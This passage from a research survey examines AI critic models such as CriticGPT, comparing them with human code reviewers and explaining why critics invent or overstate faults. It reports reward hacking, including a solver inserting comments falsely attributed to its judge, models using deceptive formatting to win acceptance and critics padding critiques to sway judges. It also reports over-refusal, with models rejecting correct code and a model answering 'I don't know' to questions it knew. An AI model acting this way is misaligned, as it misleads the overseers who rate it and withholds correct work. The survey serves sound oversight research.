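The definition of precision also makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, because the benchmark leaves out pull requests where nobody did anything after the review, which were more than half of the total. Experts who judged 150 comments directly thought that 60.7% identified real issues. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted only 36.4% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, the tool with the highest recall. They rejected 56.3%, often because the suggestion was invalid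 or didn't match the project's coding practices.

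## What the trained critics caught and missed

Most of the original CriticGPT tests, from 2024, used short Python programs with a known bug. The tests compared the model's critiques with people's, measured whether it helped human reviewers, and covered errors unlike those it had trained on.

### Critics against human reviewers

To compare the critics with people, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to review answers and write critiques by hand. The reviewers were experienced Python programmers from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training, and they usually spent most of an hour on a task. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, mostly because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. Contractors from the same pool then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own.

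On planted bugs, the raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of over 240 points. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time, with a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. The smaller lead isn't surprising, since CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and a person had already spotted each natural one.

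Critique training doesn't fully explain why the trained critics outperformed the human contractors. ChatGPT, given only a prompt asking for a critique, also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs.

The team read the human critiques to see why they did worse and gave three reasons, in order of importance: people made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some planted bugs were hard to spot. The first reason complicates the comparison, because a reviewer who stops after two comments may miss a bug they could have found by continuing. More thorough reviews might have closed part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the earlier experiment with summaries, Saunders and colleagues told their labellers to take enough time to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, and those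 working without help still found only 27% of the intended flaws in misleading summaries.

McAleese and colleagues warn that it is surely possible to find better reviewers than these contractors, ones who could have outperformed the models of the time. But the contractors were representative of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT, so they were the right comparison for deciding whether those people needed help.

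The contractors' critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented faults than CriticGPT's. Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques, presumably because they found more real faults.

### People working with a critic

To test people and critics together, the team gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's critique. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

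The results on natural bugs fit that description:

| Who wrote the critique | Comprehensiveness | Nitpicks and invented faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| A person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Raters preferred critiques written by people using CriticGPT to those written by people alone 60.4% of the time, with a 69% interval of 58.0% to 62.8%. OpenAI announced this result as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time. The figure measures only which critiques raters preferred, so it doesn't show that people with help found 60% more bugs or graded the answers more accurately.

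The joint critiques' 60.4% is also no higher than the 62.8% that CriticGPT achieved against people by itself. Under the Elo formula, raters would prefer CriticGPT's critique to the joint one about 53% of the time, which is close to a tie given the uncertainty. The person removed false claims but didn't make the critique more popular overall. This matters less for RLHF, because a person has to give the rating anyway, and the practical choice is whether that person has a critic's help.

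Reviewers who start from a completed form may check its comments without reading the code independently. That could explain why they added few comments, but the critic may also have left little to add. Saunders and colleagues instead had labellers click on a critique to adopt it, and the labellers still edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

### Errors that contractors rarely planted

McAleese and colleagues judged their critics mainly on planted bugs for most of the project, which could have led them to choose critics that are good at little else. To check, they compared how often each model caught a planted bug with how often raters found its critiques of natural bugs comprehensive. Because these measures differ, only each model's position relative to ChatGPT can be compared, not the percentages themselves. CriticGPT without search was further ahead of ChatGPT on planted bugs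 than on natural ones, which is consistent with its tendency to leave out the kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

The ratings could easily teach a critic not to mention some flaws that it can recognise. Suppose contractors often plant a wrong index but seldom plant code that solves a slightly different problem from the one the user set. A comment about an index will often match the bug description and get a high rating, but one about a misread request will rarely match, and a rater may take it for a nitpick or a fake problem. The critic would then have little incentive to mention a misread request, even though it might be able to recognise one.

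Much of what the critic learned from inserted bugs carried over to natural ones, since it beat the less-trained version of ChatGPT on those too. But McAleese and colleagues didn't study errors that are spread across a program, and the critic couldn't read more than one file. It also attached its comments to quoted passages, which works better for a wrong index than for, say, two functions that look correct separately but use different units.

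### Answers rated "flawless"

The ChatGPT answers rated "flawless", most of them not code, took the critic further from its training, yet it still identified hundreds of errors, even without search. It is tempting to conclude from the two results, 24% with critiques and 6% without, that the critic found four times as many problems, but the percentages have different denominators:

$$24\%=\frac{\text{serious problems confirmed}}{\text{answers the critic flagged}}\qquad 6\%=\frac{\text{answers rated poorly}}{\text{all answers rated again}}$$

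If the critic had flagged a quarter of 1,000 answers, reviewers would have confirmed problems in 24% of 250, or 60. Second annotators would also have found 60 by rating all 1,000 again. The critic would have found no more problems, but it would have saved 750 reviews. The comparison changes with the share that the critic flags:

| Method, for 1,000 "flawless" answers | Answers reviewed | Serious problems found |
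| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic flags 10% | 100 | 24 |
| Critic flags 25% | 250 | 60 |
| Critic flags 50% | 500 | 120 |
| Second rating of every answer, no critic | 1,000 | 60 |

McAleese and colleagues don't report what share of answers the critic flagged, so their figures show that critic-guided reviews were more productive, but not which method finds more problems in total. The table also assumes that the 24% would stay the same however many answers the critic flagged, but it would probably fall as the critic moved on to less suspicious answers.

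A critique can affect the result by determining which answers people review and by influencing what they look for. The team could have separated these effects by having people rate the flagged answers again without seeing the critiques. If reviewers had still rated about 20% of the answers poorly, the critic's main contribution would have been choosing which answers to review. If they had rated only about 6% poorly, most of the difference would have come from reading the critiques, which may have helped reviewers see real faults or persuaded them to accept false ones.

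### Picking the correct solution

The results so far depend on people's opinions of critiques or answers. Competition programming allows a more direct check, because a test suite can establish whether a solution is correct. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to the same hard problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a model-written critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code.

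The critiques led to a small improvement, but it could have been due to chance. The team suspects that the critic had too little computation compared with the process that produced the solutions. ChatGPT could rarely solve problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, so the team had to sample many solutions to get one that passed, whereas the critic wrote only one critique of each.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. Getting a passing solution then takes about a hundred attempts and a test suite to identify the success. The critic, by contrast, gets only one attempt and no tests, on a problem that a similar model nearly always gets wrong. If it raises plausible objections to both solutions, the contractor is no better off.

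This early critic was the size of GPT-4 and was used without search, and the team didn't try giving it much more computation, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger critic could do. But it is a reason not to assume that critiques raters like will lead them to the right decision.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when critiques help a judge on problems of this kind, using language models instead of people as judges. A stronger model solved competition problems, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In the baseline, the solver argued for its own solution. In the other condition, a critic from the stronger model also said whether it agreed, and why. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

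| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain was 7.3 points. The critic also helped in both of the team's pairings on abstract visual puzzles. Across all five pairings, it helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. It usually helped mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong answers.

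Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to confirm it. It would fit OpenAI's negative result if the early critic was no better than the contractors at recognising a failing solution, or if the contractors couldn't check the critic's claims in 20 minutes without running the code. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

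### The discriminator-critique gap

A critic may miss a fault because the model can't detect it, or because the model can detect it but doesn't put it into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to distinguish these cases, because a model that can tell an answer is bad without explaining why is of limited use to a human reviewer. Since they had trained one model to answer, judge and critique, they could compare the three abilities by how good the resulting answers were:

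- $G$ (generator) is the average quality of a single answer.
- $D$ (discriminator) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges less likely to contain a flaw.
- $C$ (critique) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and critiques both, and the answer with the less severe critique is kept, with a person judging validity and severity.

The discriminator-critique gap is $D-C$. Suppose a model's answers are correct 60% of the time. Choosing perfectly between two independent answers would raise accuracy to 84%, because both are wrong 16% of the time. If choosing by the model's own judgement raises accuracy to 78% ($D$) and choosing by its critiques raises it to 70% ($C$), the gap is 8 percentage points. The model can evidently detect some errors that its critiques don't convey.

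Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap between what models could detect and what they could explain on summaries and on logic puzzles that require true or false values to satisfy a formula. The gap was negative on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. On summaries, it stayed about the same as the models got larger, so there was no sign that a bigger model would explain more of what it could detect.

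A positive gap can appear even when the model isn't leaving out a known fault, because the discriminator might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose answers tend to be poor without detecting any particular flaw. A negative gap can arise because a person discards the invalid critiques. The model can then benefit from a critique that was little more than a guess, while nobody corrects its yes-or-no judgements.

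McAleese and colleagues tried to measure the gap for code by training classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small classifiers did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggested that the planted bugs had no obvious telltale sign. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They should have done very badly on those cases if the classifier had captured all of the models' knowledge.

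The classifier therefore couldn't measure what the critics could detect, possibly because it had to give a single verdict on the whole program, while a critic works through particular passages and can raise several possible faults. The team tentatively concluded that training a classifier isn't enough to extract a model's knowledge, and left the gap to future work.

### Whether the final model gets better

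A critic in RLHF is meant to help produce a better chat model, but the CriticGPT tests didn't measure whether it does. The decisive experiment would be to train one model on ratings from people who had a critic's help and another on ratings from people who didn't, then compare the code the two models write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that ratings from contractors who catch more bugs would train a better model.

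They also explain that the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. Consistent errors are worse than random ones because different raters' unrelated mistakes partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of ratings. If every rater sees the same critic's comment that a short script needs more error handling, the reward model will learn to penalise simple scripts, and the chat model will learn to pad them.

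Help from a model can make individual judgements worse. In an example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), three people working alone all correctly answered "no" to a question. Three others, who saw a model's reasons for both "yes" and "no", all answered "yes" and were less confident on average. The example was chosen because help had failed, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

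In 2022, Saunders and colleagues suggested training on assisted ratings as a next step, and in 2024 OpenAI was starting to bring critics into its labelling work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes showing critiques to raters as a natural way to improve their performance, but the CriticGPT result it cites is that raters catch more bugs. There is no known published comparison of final models trained with and without critic-assisted human ratings, though a company may have run one privately.

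*EnGRICH* (2026) trained a reward model on human-written critiques as well as preferences between answers, then used it to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model. The chat model scored 21.4 on the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, compared with 19.2 when the reward model had learned only from the preferences. Critiques can therefore improve a final model, but the preference labels stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic helps people give better labels.

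The closest substitute replaces human raters with a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In a second version, a critic first argued against the solution. The same model was trained as both solver and critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A third version rewarded correct answers directly, while the first two used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

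| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Later in training with the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned tricks such as inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who lack true answers can't tell when to stop training, so avoiding that decline could matter more than the two extra points.

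Two details limit what this implies for a critic like CriticGPT. In preliminary runs, using a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver worked no better than using none, and sometimes worse. A critic that OpenAI trained once and then gave to its raters would be closer to these fixed critics, although OpenAI could retrain it as the chat model changed. Critiques also had to be kept short, at most 150 words in the main runs. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge.

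People may also respond to arguments differently from model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall wasn't statistically significant. Human raters might therefore gain more from a critic than Kenton and colleagues' judge did, but a rater who reads a single critique has to judge its claims without the opposing answers that a debate provides.

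## Why critics invent or overstate faults

A critic's bad comments may invent a fault, nitpick, or overstate how serious a real fault is. McAleese and colleagues published three of CriticGPT's critiques of answers to security-related programming questions, and together these critiques contain all three kinds of bad comment.

### What bad comments look like

In its critique of the file-access function, CriticGPT rightly criticised the `startswith()` check but also made two other specific comments. It objected that the function opens files only for reading, which "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". The user never asked to write to files, and read-only access is the safer default. CriticGPT also warned of undefined behaviour and security risks because the code catches any exception, prints it and returns `None`. This is poor practice, because the caller gets `None` instead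 of a file and may fail later for no obvious reason, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated both issues. A reader who believed every comment would think the function had three security problems instead of one.

In another sample, a person wrote functions to encrypt and decrypt a string. CriticGPT correctly writes that the code discards the authentication tag, which is serious because the recipient can't tell whether someone has altered the message. It also writes that importing the library as `Crypto`, instead of under its "preferred" name `Cryptodome`, risks a clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments describes an invented fault, but they don't say which one.

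It is presumably the comment about the library's name. The library normally installs as `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` is the name of a separate edition, so the code isn't ignoring a preferred name. But the old and new libraries can clash if both are on the same computer. The comment therefore combines a false claim with a small true one, and a reader needs to know how the library is packaged to separate them. CriticGPT also missed that the encryption function fails on an ordinary Python string, because the library encrypts only bytes.

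The remaining sample, another answer about encryption, contains a nitpick. CriticGPT faults the code for not handling messages that aren't strings, although the user had asked for functions that work on a string.

Checking the facts can show that a fault is invented, but deciding whether a comment is overstated or a nitpick requires judging the consequences and what the reader needs. The same difficulty arises in mathematics. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a proof checker that separates critical errors from gaps in justification, and notes that a minor gap may only mean that the argument is concise.

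ChatGPT wrote more nitpicks and invented faults than CriticGPT, so critic training didn't create the tendency. But McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT's rate was still quite high. Each explanation below covers either where the tendency comes from or why training didn't reduce it further.

### Longer lists catch more bugs

Without search, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT, whereas a strong incentive to pad its list of claims would have had the opposite effect. McAleese and colleagues showed that longer lists catch more bugs, but that result doesn't show that training rewarded CriticGPT for inventing faults.

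The incentive may have affected the developers' choices more than it affected the ratings, because they compared critics mainly by critique-bug inclusion (CBI). Suppose each claim independently has a 15% chance of matching the planted bug and a 20% chance of being invented. A critic that makes two claims catches the bug 28% of the time and includes an invented fault 36% of the time. For a critic that makes six claims, the figures are 62% and 74%. A team comparing them by CBI would choose the second critic, although its individual claims are no more accurate.

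If raters favour long critiques, the critic will probably write them for every input. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with rewards from many different graders. When a grader favoured long answers, the trained model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Their explanation is that the form of an answer, unlike its content, doesn't depend on the question, so a model can apply the same habit to any question.

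### Claims that raters cannot refute

Suppose a false claim raises a critique's rating by $b$ when the rater believes it and lowers it by $c$ when the rater recognises it as false. If the rater recognises it with probability $d$, the claim raises the rating on average when

$$(1-d)\,b>d\,c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d<\frac{b}{b+c}$$

If a critic gains 1 point for a false claim that raters miss and loses 4 for one they catch, a false claim raises the critic's expected score when raters would catch it less than 20% of the time. Training should therefore remove the false claims that raters often catch and may preserve those they rarely catch. A critic that wrongly says a program crashes on ordinary input will soon lose points, because the rater can run the program, but a false complaint about package names is more likely to survive training.

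This cause is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated, because McAleese and colleagues didn't track which false claims survived training. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect, that training a model can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers, but they studied answers rather than critiques.

The problem remains when a model replaces the human rater. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared how an AI meta-reviewer and experts judged reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers. The meta-reviewer accepted 13 criticisms that the experts considered incorrect, 10 of them written by AI reviewers. In one case, the reviewed paper's method dealt with the supposed problem, but the meta-reviewer hadn't checked. It also wrongly rejected 41 criticisms, 29 of them written by people, sometimes because they were loosely worded. The counts are small, but they suggest that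 a model may give too much credit to precisely phrased criticism.

Training does even less to discourage false claims when nobody rates each claim. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that a proof checker rewarded only for giving the right overall score can earn full reward on a flawed proof while listing problems that don't exist.

### Training mostly on flawed answers

A critic can also raise more false alarms simply because it meets more sound answers in use than it did in training. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are flawed, $s$ the share of flawed answers that the critic flags, and $f$ the share of sound answers that it flags. When it flags an answer, the probability that the answer is really flawed is

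$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Take an invented critic that flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones:

| Share of answers that are flawed | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 97% |
| 56% | 84% |
| 10% | 31% |

In the last row, the critic flags 260 of every 1,000 answers, of which 80 are flawed and 180 are sound. It behaves the same way in all three rows, so someone who tested it only on sets of mostly flawed answers would trust it far too much.

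Training on deliberately flawed answers might also encourage critics to invent faults. If 90% of the training answers are flawed, a critic that always claims a fault is right that an answer is flawed 90% of the time, and it has few chances to learn when to say nothing. If only 10% of answers were flawed, the same critic would be wrong 90% of the time.

CriticGPT's training data was less lopsided than that, because it included unaltered answers and only about 56% of all the answers had planted bugs. The share with some fault must have been higher, since some of the unaltered answers contained ChatGPT's own mistakes.

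McAleese and colleagues don't test this cause by varying the proportion of altered answers and measuring false alarms on sound code. Every answer in their two main test sets had a known bug, so neither set could be used to measure how often CriticGPT criticises a correct program. The nearest evidence is that reviewers confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the flagged "flawless" answers. The other 76% could include real but smaller faults as well as invented ones. A rate this low would be expected from a critic reviewing mostly good answers, but a critic could also do badly on these answers for other reasons, since most of them weren't code.

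### Exploiting the reward model's errors

A reward model's score combines a critique's quality with some error, so choosing the highest-scoring critique favours both high quality and errors that raise the score. Under the simplifying assumption that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable among the candidates, error accounts on average for half of the chosen critique's lead in score over a typical candidate. With more candidates, both the lead and the error grow. Reinforcement learning also favours high scores, over many updates, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

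There is good evidence that models trained against a model judge exploit its mistakes. In *RLSR* (2025), models trained against small language-model judges quickly learned to get wrong answers accepted with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, though GPT-4o resisted such attempts as a judge. The clearest case for critics is Kenton and colleagues' critic, which swayed its judge by writing at length.

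In Yue and Vance's experiments, models learned to give wrong answers that their own judge accepted, but mainly on questions they had trained on. On those questions, a model's own judge accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions. This suggests that misrating one of a critic's comments about one program would do little lasting harm. But a reward model that overvalues a whole type of comment, such as complaints about broad exception handling, could teach the critic to make that type of comment everywhere.

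Overstatement may have a related cause. Planted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones, so alarming language in the training critiques would often have accompanied a correct description of a serious bug. A reward model that couldn't distinguish real faults from invented ones might learn to reward the language instead. This is a guess, and the ratings can't test it because the form didn't ask about exaggeration. McAleese and colleagues don't report a test of whether CriticGPT exploited its reward model, but CriticGPT invented faults less often than ChatGPT, which suggests that any such effect was weaker than the benefits of training.

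### Models that reject correct code

Models not trained as critics also invent faults. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected a correct and a buggy short Python program for each of more than 700 tasks. They asked five models whether each program met its written requirement, without letting them run it. The simplest prompt required only a yes or no. Another also required an explanation, and the full prompt required an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

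The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs on the two larger benchmarks.

| Correct programs rejected (%) | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
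| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama reject many more of them but had mixed effects on the other three models. Asking for a fix as well raised every model's rejection rate above its rate with the simplest prompt on both benchmarks.

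The harsher prompts caught more bugs. With the full prompt, GPT-4o accepted almost no buggy programs on MBPP, down from 19, but it rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184.

Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompts lead models to audit the code more deeply. But the prompts asked for the verdict first, so writing an explanation afterwards can't have uncovered the faults that led to the verdict. The prompts' wording may matter more. In the full prompt, the remaining steps apply only if the answer is no, which could suggest that a no is expected. Asking a critic for problems creates a similar bias.

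Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that the task didn't contain, as CriticGPT did when it complained about messages that weren't strings. False claims about boundary cases accounted for 13.2%, and misreadings of the task for 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, but the models were asked whether the code met the requirement, so they had little reason to mention either.

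A critic could also be right that a program was broken but point the reader to the wrong cause. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program under the full prompt, its explanation matched the recorded symptom 98.2% of the time but the recorded type of bug only 59.1% of the time. GPT-4o itself judged these matches, so the figures are approximate.

Some of the rejections were probably reasonable. A short task description can have more than one sensible reading, and a model may have rejected a program that passed the tests but did not fit the model's interpretation. Jin and Chen also used one wording for each prompt, and newer models may do better.

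*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found the same bias in judgements of human-written code. All the models tested underestimated how often such code was correct. They sometimes misunderstood a statement or complained about code they couldn't see, such as part of Java's standard library. In a few cases, the model was right and the tests had missed a bug.

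Jin and Chen studied general models responding to prompts, so the tendency to over-criticise that they found is not an effect of training on planted errors. The other explanations are therefore less needed to account for how the tendency begins. A critic trained from a similar model already has it at the start, and training on the ratings then has to remove it.

### How false criticism affects reviewers

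OpenAI says its trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented faults, but doesn't say how often. The closest test of this effect comes from a different field. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to score teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The team had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original on a five-point scale. Of the 26 usable planted errors, 17 were too harsh and 9 too generous.

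The experts rated how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores. Given one planted error and one accurate score, they would agree less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were suspicious of many of the errors, but far from all. Conditions were also favourable for spotting errors. The experts had already watched and scored the videos, the instructions told them that the assistant could be wrong, and the team had kept only errors that could be detected from the video. By contrast, OpenAI's contractors began with a form that CriticGPT had already filled in.

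Help from the AI judge reduced the experts' average scoring error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But Dong and colleagues measured this only on scores they hadn't altered, so the figures exclude any harm from the planted errors.

People may do worse when they have less knowledge of their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

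A shared critique can also make reviewers' judgements more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after seeing the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with only one paper can't show that the critique caused the agreement, or that the new ratings were worse. But if a shared critique does make ratings more alike, its mistakes will influence all the raters.

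This is why McAleese and colleagues warned that consistent biases in labels could degrade RLHF. Yue and Vance have since provided clear evidence that a few consistent errors can do a lot of damage. One of their judges rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers that a Llama model gave about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the held-out questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked that reply, it answered 94% of them correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

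To test whether those verdicts were the cause, they changed only how a more lenient grader treated the 12 answers. When the grader accepted all of them, the model refused 5% of the known capitals, and when the grader rejected all of them, the model refused 90%. With random rejections at the same level of strictness, the model refused only 4% to 5%. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss in this category either, because the judges rejected the same answers. The loss was not visible in the overall accuracy or refusal rate.

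The graders in these experiments judged short factual answers, and a human rater can overrule a critic. But if a critic regularly claims that broad exception handling is a security risk, and raters usually believe it, the chat model might learn to avoid a whole style of programming because of a fault that was rarely there. The cause might not be visible in the model's average ratings.

### When a false claim is cheap to check

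False claims do less harm if people can easily check them. Contractors working with CriticGPT removed many of the faults it invented. Jin and Chen also found that they could overturn most false rejections by running the original program and the model's proposed fix against tests. On MBPP, the average rejection rate for correct code fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, with little increase in the number of buggy programs accepted. But these tests included the benchmark's own, which had been used to establish that the programs were correct, so a reviewer without good tests couldn't expect the same improvement.

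Models can help check whether reported faults are real. The best method in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) distinguished real warnings from false ones with 93% to 94% accuracy and took less time than manual review. The warnings came from conventional bug-finding tools and mostly concerned memory-safety bugs that had clear patterns and fit in short pieces of code.

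The form of an AI's help affects how accurately human reviewers judge its claims. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. When people saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy improved where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. That result was for the sentences the AI was least confident about. As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

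Explanations tied to evidence need not be harmful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations quoting the relevant evidence didn't make people rely on wrong advice more than no explanation did. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to choose which law it broke. When the AI was wrong, they were 28 percentage points more likely to choose correctly with "evaluative" help, which weighs evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional recommendation and explanation.

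CriticGPT's comments vary a lot in how easily a contractor can check them. A contractor can quickly test its comment on `startswith()`, but its warning about undefined behaviour includes nothing they can test.

Checking doesn't always correct a mistake, either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read answers written by GPT-4 and then did their own research online. They became more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. A contractor who looked up the supposed clash between encryption libraries could find pages confirming that such clashes happen, and accept the comment without asking whether one was likely here.

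The hypothetical critic that works on mostly sound answers raises 180 false alarms per 1,000 answers. If each takes five minutes to dismiss, that adds up to 15 hours. This excludes any loss of trust, which OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment counts separately.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if the critic supplies evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets a checker uphold the claim within a fixed budget. Under that rule, the comment about `startswith()` would pass if the critic gave one example path, and the warning about undefined behaviour would fail. The rule would also reject real faults that take longer to confirm than the budget allows, as subtle bugs often do.

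## Rewards that check whether a claimed fault is real

CriticGPT lost reward for an invented fault only if a rater noticed it and marked the critique down. Later methods build a check into the reward. Those described below train critics on natural errors in model-written answers, so nobody has to insert errors. They differ most importantly in whether a critic can still earn full reward when it makes a false claim.

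### Rewarding the verdict

The simplest reward compares the critic's overall verdict with a known one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started this way when it trained the proof checker in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025. The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The critic, which DeepSeek calls a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds and predicts the score. If $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ the mathematician's, the reward is

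$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

Suppose a proof should score 0.5 because it skips a step in an induction. One critique describes a nonexistent gap elsewhere in the proof and predicts 0.5. Another points out the skipped step but treats it as fatal and predicts 0. A reward based only on the predicted score gives the first critique 1 and the second 0.5. Self-Play Critic has the same weakness because it also rewards only the verdict.

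A critic can exploit the loophole only on flawed answers, because it loses reward if it claims a fault in a sound proof and lowers the proof's score accordingly.

Models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts with doctoral-level training annotate 888 model-written proofs, then tested 11 models as critics. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs. Its score on those proofs fell to 55.1% when the test also considered whether it had identified the errors the experts had marked. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 points.

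### Checking the critique as well

DeepSeek's answer was meta-verification, a second check on whether the faults a critic claims are real. Mathematicians graded critiques from an early version of the verifier, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the issues existed and whether they justified the predicted score. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied its grade into the reward:

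$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The table uses the proof worth 0.5 again, and the meta-verifier grades in it are invented but plausible.

| Critique | Predicted score | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An invented gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
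| The skipped step, treated as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The skipped step and an invented gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The skipped step, treated as minor | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

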